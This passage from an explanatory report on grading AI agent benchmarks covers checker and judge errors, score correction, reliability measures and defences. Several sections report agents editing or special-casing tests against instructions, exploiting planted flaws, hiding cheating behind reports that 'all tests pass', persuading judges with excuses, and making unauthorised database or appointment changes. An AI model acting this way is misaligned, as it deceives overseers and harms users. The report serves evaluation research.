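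Before use, each check also had to accept the reference answer and three correct answers worded differently, and reject three nearly correct answers and the reference answers to other tasks. A language model then searched for more answers that the check would misjudge. This procedure is close to what both Anthropic and Zhu et al. recommend, but it adds wrong answers.

On runs by a "teacher" agent, these checks agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time. The teacher followed detailed plans that people had refined, and the judge passed 757 of its 768 runs, so a program that passed every run would have agreed with the judge 98.6% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the checks seldom reject correct answers, but weak evidence about whether they accept wrong ones. This comparison used no human labels. In a separate test, the judge agreed with people on 98.5% of 200 randomly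 chosen runs, which Ishmam and Marino attribute to the tasks having little ambiguity.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied customer service agents on airline and shopping tasks from τ²-Bench. In one task, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark's checker failed the run because the final database was wrong. The model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that read the conversation and the agent's tool calls, wrongly passed it.

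Two people, including Im, labelled 120 runs. When the results were weighted to represent all 2,160 runs in the study, the checker matched their labels on 81.8% of runs and the judge on 58.4%. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a run twice, so few of its errors were random. It passed about 96% of all runs.

This table lists the comparisons. For WebArena and WorkArena, the judge is GPT-4o, and agreement is calculated from the published precision and recall.

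| Tasks | Where success mostly shows | Checker agrees with people | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Wording of answers, content of pages | 76.8% | 81.3% |
| WorkArena | Records and form fields | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| OpenComputer | Files, cells and settings | 94.2% | 79.2% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer database | 81.8% | 58.4% |

WebArena is the only benchmark where the judge agrees with humans more often than the rule-based checker does. Many of its tasks end in an answer that an agent can word in several ways. In desktop and customer-service tasks, the outcome is stored in a cell or database record that a checker can read directly but that may not be in the judge's input.

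Agreement also depends on the quality of the checker. The WebArena row covers the original 2023 rules, which WebArena Verified has since tightened and repaired, while the OpenComputer row covers checkers after repairs. Before those repairs, OpenComputer's checkers matched human verdicts on 85.2% of tasks, much closer to the judge's 79.2%.

Judges differ just as much, partly because of the evidence they receive. When Dong and colleagues took the screenshots away from their two models, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Access to the machine can also help. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that can open files and query databases after the agent has finished. On OSWorld it passed 13.9% of the runs that the official checkers had failed, while an ordinary judge limited to recorded observations passed 27.9%. Part of this improvement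 came from the new judge leaving 22% of runs undecided, which counted as failures. Sun and colleagues also treated the OSWorld checkers' verdicts as correct, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been the checkers' mistakes.

Giving Im's judge the full conversation or the airline's written policy did not make it much better at catching forbidden changes. Of the 11 runs in which the agent made one, the judge passed at least 10 in every set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6. With the policy, the stronger judge failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct runs.

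Better design can close much of the gap between automatic and human verdicts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built at Microsoft that picks out the most relevant screenshots for each requirement of a task. On the paper's data, its false-pass rate was between 1% and 8%, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's earlier judge and at least 22% for WebJudge. The new judge uses a more recent model than the earlier ones did, but redesign clearly mattered, because its kappa with human labels rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 rounds of changes. By then it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. The low precision of the judges in AgentRewardBench is therefore a poor guide to what a carefully built judge can do in 2026.

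### How errors change a score

Suppose people have measured a grader's false-fail and false-pass rates. An agent's score then has two parts, the real successes that the grader passes and the real failures that it passes by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

With the WebArena figures, this gives an observed success rate of 38.4% × 0.538 + 61.6% × 0.089 = 20.6% + 5.5% = 26.1%, or 81 of 310 runs. The agents actually completed 38.4%. With the same error rates, an agent that failed every task would score 8.9% and a perfect one 53.8%, so the checker overstates the success of very weak agents and understates that of strong ones.

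If the grader's error rates are the same for two agents, the observed gap between them is smaller than the true gap, but their order stays the same. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate), which is 0.449 here, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 4.5 points. The order would reverse only if the two error rates added up to more than 100%.

The order can reverse much more easily when the error rates differ between agents. Suppose agent A is better but answers in full sentences, which the checker often rejects, and agent B gives bare names and numbers:

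| | True rate | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 30% | 5% | 44% |
| Agent B | 50% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

Agent A falls behind as soon as its false-fail rate exceeds 20%, if the other numbers stay the same.

In Lù and colleagues' data, the rule-based checker reversed the experts' ranking of two agents on WebArena. The experts judged that GPT-4o had completed 42.3% of its tasks and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, 33.3%. The checker gave them 25.6% and 29.5%. GPT-4o had 33 successes by the experts' count but only 20 passes, so the checker must have failed at least 13 of those successes. With GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen2.5-VL still scored higher, at 52.6% to GPT-4o's 50.0%. Each agent attempted 78 tasks, so Qwen2.5-VL led by only two or three tasks in each case, but many published rankings depend on gaps of that size.

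The formula also works backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a set of human-labelled runs, correcting the score, and publishing a confidence interval with it.

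The correction cannot make up for a bad grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Im's figures imply that the judge passed about 92% of real failures and failed about 3% of real successes, which makes the denominator less than 0.05. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would then move the corrected rate by more than 20 points.

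Using one set of labelled runs to correct several agents' scores takes less labelling, but it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every agent. In the WebArena data they evidently differed, and a shared correction would still have ranked GPT-4o below Qwen2.5-VL. People would have to label some runs from each agent, both passes and failures.

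## Passing a check without doing the task

A checker tests for a sign of success, such as a phrase, a database record or a line in a test report, and passes anything that produces the sign. Suppose an agent must work out a customer's refund and write the amount in a file, and the checker compares that amount with the correct one. If the correct amount is zero and the checker reads an empty file as zero, an agent that crashes at the start gets accidental credit. If the folder contains an answer sheet, an agent can copy the amount from it, a shortcut the task's author did not foresee. An agent can also interfere with the grader by changing the checker or the amount it uses as the correct answer.

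A shortcut is fairly easy to tell from interference because it doesn't tamper with the grader. It is harder to tell whether an agent meant to cheat, since an agent that copies from an answer sheet may have mistaken it for ordinary reference material. Researchers therefore look for stronger evidence, such as a remark in the agent's written reasoning or a disobeyed instruction. It is a different problem when an agent tries to make a repair but its wrong patch passes weak tests.

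### The agent that did nothing

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested customer service agents on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools that read or change a database. Each run earns a reward

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one expected database. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will take whichever option saves more money if only one is possible. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64", the savings from the two options.

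Comparing whole databases is stricter than searching for keywords, because it also catches changes that nobody asked for. The comparison works only if each task has a single right outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and reworded instructions that turned out to be ambiguous. They also warned that a pass might be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes, because the final database is the same as if it had asked.

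In 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), the correct outcome is an unchanged database. For example, a customer asks for a refund, and the agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and decline. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned an empty reply to everything. It passed all 19 tasks, scoring 38%, because it left the database unchanged and these tasks required no particular text in the reply. In a talk on the same work, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu compares this score with 35% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high model.

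Repeating the runs would not have exposed the problem. τ-bench measures reliability with pass^*k*, the chance that an agent passes a task in all *k* trials. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from about 61% for one trial to about 25% for eight. The empty agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any *k*.

The no-change tasks are still useful, since an agent that wrongly grants the refund fails them. But a single score combines restraint with the ability to complete tasks. Two agents could both score 50%, one by passing all 19 no-change tasks and 6 of the other 31, and the other by passing 8 no-change tasks and 17 of the others. The second would be far better at changing a booking and far worse at refusing a forbidden change. Separate scores for the two groups would show this difference.

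Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that sent the customer the entire database, which included every possible answer. It scored 40% on the airline tasks, but all except 2 of those points came from the same credit for changing nothing. It scored 9.6% on the shop tasks, where sending the database added 3.6 points.

### Ten benchmarks against a checklist

These results come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 after studying 17 benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity (whether a task measures the intended ability), outcome validity (whether the verdict is right), and reporting, including whether developers disclose known flaws.

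They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the project's website, give the percentage of applicable items that each benchmark satisfied:

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
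|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench (computer security) | 100 | 100 | 69.2 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 100 | 90 | 92.3 |
| GAIA (general questions) | 100 | 60 | 53.8 |
| OSWorld | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 |
| τ-bench | 50 | 100 | 46.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 30.8 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | 50 | 80 | 53.8 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 50 | 60 | 46.2 |
| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 46.2 |
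| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | 0 | 80 | 53.8 |

The percentages count items without weighting them by how much damage each flaw does. SWE-bench Verified scored 50% for outcome validity because it satisfied one of two items. τ-bench has full marks for task validity, even though the paper uses the 38% result as its example of a breach of task validity. The detailed assessment recorded that fault under outcome validity. The experiments that measured individual flaws are more informative than these percentages.

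Zhu and colleagues found that flaws in WebArena's answer checking overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. An agent could pass the substring check with an answer full of irrelevant text. The model judge accepted an empty reply where the reference was "N/A". On a question about how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, it also accepted an answer that came to 53 minutes when the reference was 63. Gan and colleagues' audit suggests that errors that understate performance may well be larger, but the two studies used different agents, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other.

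SWE-Lancer had a more serious flaw. It stored its tests where agents could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One check looked for a certain command in a database log, but a command can appear there without having run. This flaw overstated success by 32.5 percentage points. Another checked whether the application under attack had contacted a forbidden server, but agents could pass by contacting the server directly. The team noticed this because agents passed that check suspiciously often, and blocking direct contact lowered success rates by 10%. Zhu and colleagues put the total reduction in overestimation at 33 percentage points, so the first repair accounts for almost all of it.

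### How often capable models do this

An empty agent or a deliberate attacker can reveal a weakness in a check, but not how often ordinary agents exploit it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this with coding tasks that no honest agent can pass. A language model altered the tests to contradict the instructions, so any pass violates the instructions. For example, if a function should return 2 for a certain input, the altered test might require 3. The agent could read and edit the tests, but was told not to change them, and to stop and explain if any were wrong.

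GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 each passed about half of the tasks with contradictory tests. On a set of 103 short programming problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

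These rates don't measure how many passes on an ordinary benchmark are undeserved, because ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution. Some of the behaviour could also be innocent, since tests in real projects are often more precise than the written description and an agent might assume that the tests are right. But the instructions covered this conflict explicitly. When agents could also stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory version fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. For the OpenAI models, at least, much of the behaviour seems to have come from having no accepted way to give up.

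Agents also take shortcuts when they have a choice. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build models that predict values from tables. Each task had a planted flaw that let an agent raise its score on a public test set without learning anything that would help predict new data. Two of the three tasks also had an honest solution. The third contained only noise, so the proper response was to report that there was nothing to learn. Two model judges classed 57.1% of runs as exploiting the flaw, and six of the seven agents showed they had recognised the problem in at least 88% of those runs.

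In half of the runs, the instructions were only to improve the score, so exploiting the flaw was arguably what the user had requested. The other half included a rule against such methods, which lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, with most of that drop coming from GPT-5.4. In *ImpossibleBench*, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate on contradictory programming problems from 92% to 1%. An instruction that works for one model and task may not work for another.

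The most direct evidence comes from passes on a real benchmark. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports how many passes on samples of SWE-Bench Pro tasks involved a violation:

| Model | Passes counted | Passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 1.9% |
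| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The samples differ between the two companies and cover a small part of the benchmark, so the table can't be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's. Within each company, the rate rose steeply and then fell steeply, which suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour and that more capable models don't necessarily show more of it. The rate also varies by benchmark. On MCP Atlas, the highest rate among three Claude models was 0.34%.

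Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed every route to the answer and found that nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn this in training environments that leak answers. That is plausible, but observing models after training can't establish it. Zhong and colleagues had found more violations in *ImpossibleBench* on tasks that were originally easier. The two results are compatible. An agent that can solve an easy problem honestly has no need to search for the answer, but honest work never passes in *ImpossibleBench*, and easier tasks there are also easier to get around.

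### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to run an agent that does nothing. It takes a few lines of code and shows how much of the score an agent can get without acting. A random-answer baseline shows how much it can get by guessing. If a quarter of a benchmark's tasks had yes-or-no answers and the rest could not be guessed, random answers would score 12.5% on average. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA had published a result for any trivial agent.

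It is harder to prevent agents from passing without doing the task than to find cases where they can. τ-bench could require a refusal with the correct reason, but then the checker would have to recognise many ways of refusing. It could instead require the agent to look up the ticket first. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring the process alongside the outcome, but requiring any particular step may fail an agent that found another good way to do the task, as action matching does.

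Hiding the tests stops an agent from fitting its work to the exact cases. In *ImpossibleBench*, this cut passes on the impossible tasks to near zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, probably because some details appear only in the tests. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored scores on the solvable tasks and prevented edits, but agents could still write code for the cases they had seen.

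Hidden tests have a mixed record of detecting cheating. They worked well in *BAITBENCH* because the hidden data lacked the planted flaw, so undeserved gains disappeared. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that, on programming problems, hidden tests caught very little that a model judge missed. A hidden test helps detect a shortcut only if it differs from the visible tests in whatever way the shortcut depends on.

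Hiding tests or making them read-only is not enough if the agent's code can alter the reported results. Most coding benchmarks have to run that code to grade it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, which separates running the code from judging it. The agent's code runs in a fresh environment that receives the test inputs but never the expected answers. A program outside that environment holds the answers and grades the outputs against them.

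AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to this system, at a median cost of about $10 each. Most of the other 22 did not fit, for example because they required a running service or had to meet a speed target. On ordinary attempts, SplitBench agreed with the original graders 98.7% of the time, so the added security rarely changed the verdict.

Houlamy and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 try to pass the converted tasks without solving them, with access to the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of 168 completed attempts. None of the other 42 exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, although the attacker was told not to try to break out of its environment. Separation protects the grader from interference, but it does not fix weak tests from the original benchmarks, which 33 of the 42 exploited. One such test requires only that the right number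 appear somewhere in a file, the same weakness that lets an agent pass by listing every answer.

Developers can look for these weaknesses by attacking their own checkers before release, as the OSWorld 2.0 team did. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the search with a tool, BenchJack, which reached nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a task. They then alternated attacks and repairs, and after three rounds BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in WebArena or OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after a round of repairs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to basic design choices such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment. Those benchmarks need a redesign, which takes much more work than a patch. A clean result shows only that this attacker found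 nothing, and developers have to repeat the review when the benchmark changes or attackers improve.

The last defence is to read a random sample of passes, including the trajectories. This can catch problems that nobody anticipated, but it takes time, and a small sample can miss them. If 5% of passes were undeserved, a reader who checked 60 passes would still have about a 5% chance of finding no undeserved ones (0.95⁶⁰).

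Model judges can review more passing runs, but their results are uneven. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of violations on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents had to rebuild existing programs, a majority of nine judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models with internet access. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks.

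These defences work better together. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark that applies the checklist with a held-out test set, a separate agent to compute the scores, and another agent to inspect every trajectory for gaming. The final design blocks the shortcuts found in a pilot study. The setup is elaborate, but it still has no human baseline.

### Persuading a judge

Rubrics and preference grading can also be fooled, because an agent can persuade a person or a model judge with a confident summary, a polished layout or a plausible excuse. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, the agent had to make Django use the current names of two database settings, but the altered test required an old name. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and said it was preserving "backward compatibility". The model judge monitoring the run accepted this, although the change defeated the purpose of the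 task. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the request. The judges in Lù and colleagues' study were similarly easy to convince.

An auditor usually has more to go on when an agent games a checker:

| What earned the pass | What an auditor can find | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | A nearly empty trajectory | Run a do-nothing agent |
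| A copied answer | The step where the agent opened the source, unless it remembered the answer from training | Read the trajectory |
| A changed test or grader | Files that differ from the originals | Compare the files and grade again |
| Persuasive presentation | Often only the work and the judge's verdict | Judge the work again, preferably without the agent's commentary |

The auditor has to look for this evidence because agents rarely volunteer it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes another set of impossible coding tasks, on which GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of runs. Across three models, the agent clearly told the user about the conflict between the tests and the instructions in only 72 of 264 cheating runs (27%). An agent's report that "all tests pass" may be true even when it cheated.

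Persuasion is harder to detect because good presentation is often part of good work. A clear summary helps readers of a sound report but can also make a weak one look better, so an auditor can't tell from the summary alone whether the work is sound. If the grader used a rubric, the auditor can compare each criterion marked as met with the deliverable. A preference for one result over another may come without reasons, in which case the auditor has to repeat the whole comparison.

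## What a passed check does not show

An agent can do a task honestly and earn a correct pass, and the user may still be unhappy with the result. Patch A from the `average` example correctly passes the unit tests because it raises the right error for every column without numbers. But the tests don't measure whether the agent wrote forty lines where two would do, deleted the comments in another function, or would fail the same task on another attempt. They also don't measure whether the user needs an hour to tidy the patch before anyone can use it.

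### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much this matters for SWE-bench Verified. METR asked four software maintainers whether they would accept patches written by agents. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one maintains pytest (which runs tests). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

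The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from agents running five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would a real contribution, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. The decisions were hypothetical, so no patch entered the real projects.

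Maintainers sometimes reject good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of these. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

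The gap is large, but its size is uncertain because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could reject a patch because it did not properly solve the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only patches rejected for the last reason clearly deserved to pass the tests. If a patch passed without solving the issue, the tests were too weak, so part of the 24-point gap comes from flawed tests and not from qualities that sound tests would leave unmeasured.

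The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to solve the issue. Acceptance hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now had poor code quality as their only fault. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing patches in the review (61 and 63), but the maintainers judged GPT-5's code to be substantially worse, a difference that the test results alone did not show.

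The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its gap could reflect the project's standards, that person's strictness, or both.

### One attempt and no feedback

METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the code. It therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't produce acceptable patches, and it expects better instructions or feedback would solve many of the problems. Some of the conditions helped the agents; for instance, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add.

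A rejected patch can still be useful if it needs only a small correction. The maintainers rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and METR recalculated the results, counting any rating above 80% as a success. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so most of the rejected patches apparently needed more than a small correction. A direct way to measure usefulness would be to compare how long it takes to finish a patch with and without an agent. An earlier METR study found that AI slowed open-source developers down in early 2025, when the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

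A patch that a maintainer has merged may still not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-examined 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant speedup or made the software slower.

METR also found that acceptance had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but called this weak evidence. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that led the field when they came out.

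The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the acceptance rates by predicting each one from the others. A flat line had the smallest error (0.0100), followed by a line with a single step (0.0117) and a rising line (0.0129). The post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

That conclusion is too strong for data on five models. With so few points, a flat line can easily predict best even when there is a real upward trend. Acceptance rates also miss some kinds of progress, such as Claude Opus 4's shift from failed tests to poor style. The newest model in the data dates from September 2025, so neither analysis covers the agents of late 2026. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects gaps of this size to close quickly as capabilities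 grow.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Suppose a receptionist at a clinic asks an agent to move Ms Okafor's appointment to Thursday at 2 pm. Mr Lund already has that slot, so the agent moves him to Friday and gives his slot to Ms Okafor. The checker looks up her appointment, finds it on Thursday at 2 pm and passes the run, even though Mr Lund will turn up on the wrong day.

A check that only confirms a requested appointment change can pass even if the agent also altered other appointments. A second rule, that every other appointment must stay the same, would catch this. The first rule is a postcondition, which requires that the requested change has happened, and the second is a frame condition, which requires that nothing else has changed. τ-bench covers both by comparing whole databases. Where correct runs can differ, whoever writes the check has to list the harmless differences, such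 as new timestamps and log entries, and any that are missing from the list will cause correct runs to fail.

Frame conditions, which specify what a run must leave unchanged, are easy to get slightly wrong. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs, added one unwanted change to each and tested whether the checkers detected it. In one task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received it twice. The run still passed because AppWorld's tests checked that existing requests hadn't changed and that new ones went to the right people, but didn't count the new requests.

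Abrich repeated the last action in 16 types of AppWorld task. In 11, the repeat did not change the data further. In the other five it did, and the tests detected the extra change in three but missed it in two. A rule on the number of new records detected the change in those two as well, without failing any correct run.

WorkArena's form checker missed more errors, passing all 36 runs with an extra field filled in when it ran only after submission. A script in the web page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field outside the task, but the flag disappears when the agent submits the form and a new page loads. Abrich planted these errors by hand, so the results do not show how often agents make them. Similar mistakes do occur, though, and 29 of the failed runs that AppWorld's developers recorded include the same payment request twice.

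### Steps that leave no trace in the final state

Even a perfect comparison of the records before and after a run can miss what happened in between. The table shows three ways the clinic's agent could free the slot or decide what to do, and which checks would catch each one.

| What the agent did | Ms Okafor's appointment | All other appointments | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved Mr Lund to Friday | Pass | Fail | Fail |
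| Moved Mr Lund to Friday, found a second room and moved him back, so that he got two confusing texts | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Read Mr Lund's medical notes to see if he could wait, then used the second room | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The same goes for rules about the order of steps, such as τ-bench's rule that the agent must ask the customer to confirm a return first. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches the trajectory for a message asking the user to confirm. Its main score counts a task only if the agent completed it and followed every rule. Three agents using GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% while following every rule. The search compares the agent's message with a template, so a clear but unusually worded question could fail, just as a correct answer can fail a keyword check.

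*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, which scores completion and violations separately. It has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. The checker reads the trajectory, collects every change the agent made, and removes the authorised ones and some routine bookkeeping:

unauthorised changes = changes made − changes allowed

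If anything is left, the run contains a violation. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage commits a violation if it also comments on the linked internal ticket.

Eleven models met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of the runs that met it also contained an unauthorised change. Forty-five deliberately ambiguous tasks raise the second figure, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. In these tasks the goal automatically counts as met, but the agent is supposed to ask for clarification, and any change it makes before asking is a violation. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

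Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. In a smaller test on three models, a policy of confirming changes first cut violations by 52% to 71%, but also lowered the goal completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

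SABench measures whether the agent had permission, not whether it did harm. An extra comment on a ticket, for example, may be welcome. SABench also doesn't check what the agent reads, so it would not detect that an agent had read the medical notes. Violations are not the main problem in every setting. On the tasks with forbidden actions or protected records in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, agents kept to those restrictions in 91.2% of 2,640 runs, and most failures came from unfinished work.

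### Passing once and passing every time

A single pass doesn't show that the agent would pass again. τ-bench uses **pass^k**, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, whereas **pass@k** is the chance that at least one does.

If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each run and the runs are independent, it has about a 41% chance of passing four runs out of four (0.8⁴ = 0.4096) and a 99.8% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.2⁴). Its score therefore depends heavily on which measure is used.

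Testers don't know the true chance, so they run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and estimate both measures. Yao and colleagues give these formulas, in which C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

For a task run *n* times, the estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. If an agent passes 8 of 10 runs, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures every group of four includes a success. The benchmark's score on each measure is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

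The 33% is lower than the 41% above because 8 out of 10 is only an estimate of the agent's true chance. Raising an estimate to the fourth power gives too high a result on average, since a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an unlucky set lowers it. Counting groups avoids this bias. The result can be read as the chance that *k* new runs will all succeed only if the runs are independent and use the same set-up, as *Bank-World* (2026) points out. Runs are not independent if, for example, one outage spoils several of them.

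It is also wrong to take a benchmark's overall success rate and raise it to the power *k*, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always passes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^4 of 80%, while an agent with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^4 of 41%. Results from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which ran each task eight times, include some striking contrasts:

| Model | One run | All of four | All of eight |
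|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 19% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same success rate. But Gemini passes mostly the same tasks each time, so a user could learn which tasks to give it, while Kimi's successes are spread over tasks that it also often fails.

Which measure matters depends on whether failed runs can be discarded. If a programmer can test ten patches and keep the one that works, pass@10 fairly describes what the agent offers. An agent that works unattended needs a high pass^k, because nobody can take back a bad reply to a customer. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of runs on 507 business tasks. Over 20 runs, its pass@20 was 89.4% and its pass^20 was 10.9%. The pass^20 figure is slightly too high because it comes from raising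 each task's pass rate to the twentieth power, so a task with one failure in 20 runs still counts as 0.36 of a success.

Randomness in how a model picks its words explains only part of the inconsistency between runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) removed this randomness for three models on OSWorld. Two became more consistent and the third became less so. Clearer instructions helped more reliably. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the checker required, a GPT-5 agent passed 57.6% of them in all three runs, up from 45.4%. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from the agent interpreting a vague request differently from run to run.

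When a new agent beats an old one by two points in a single run, the difference may be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

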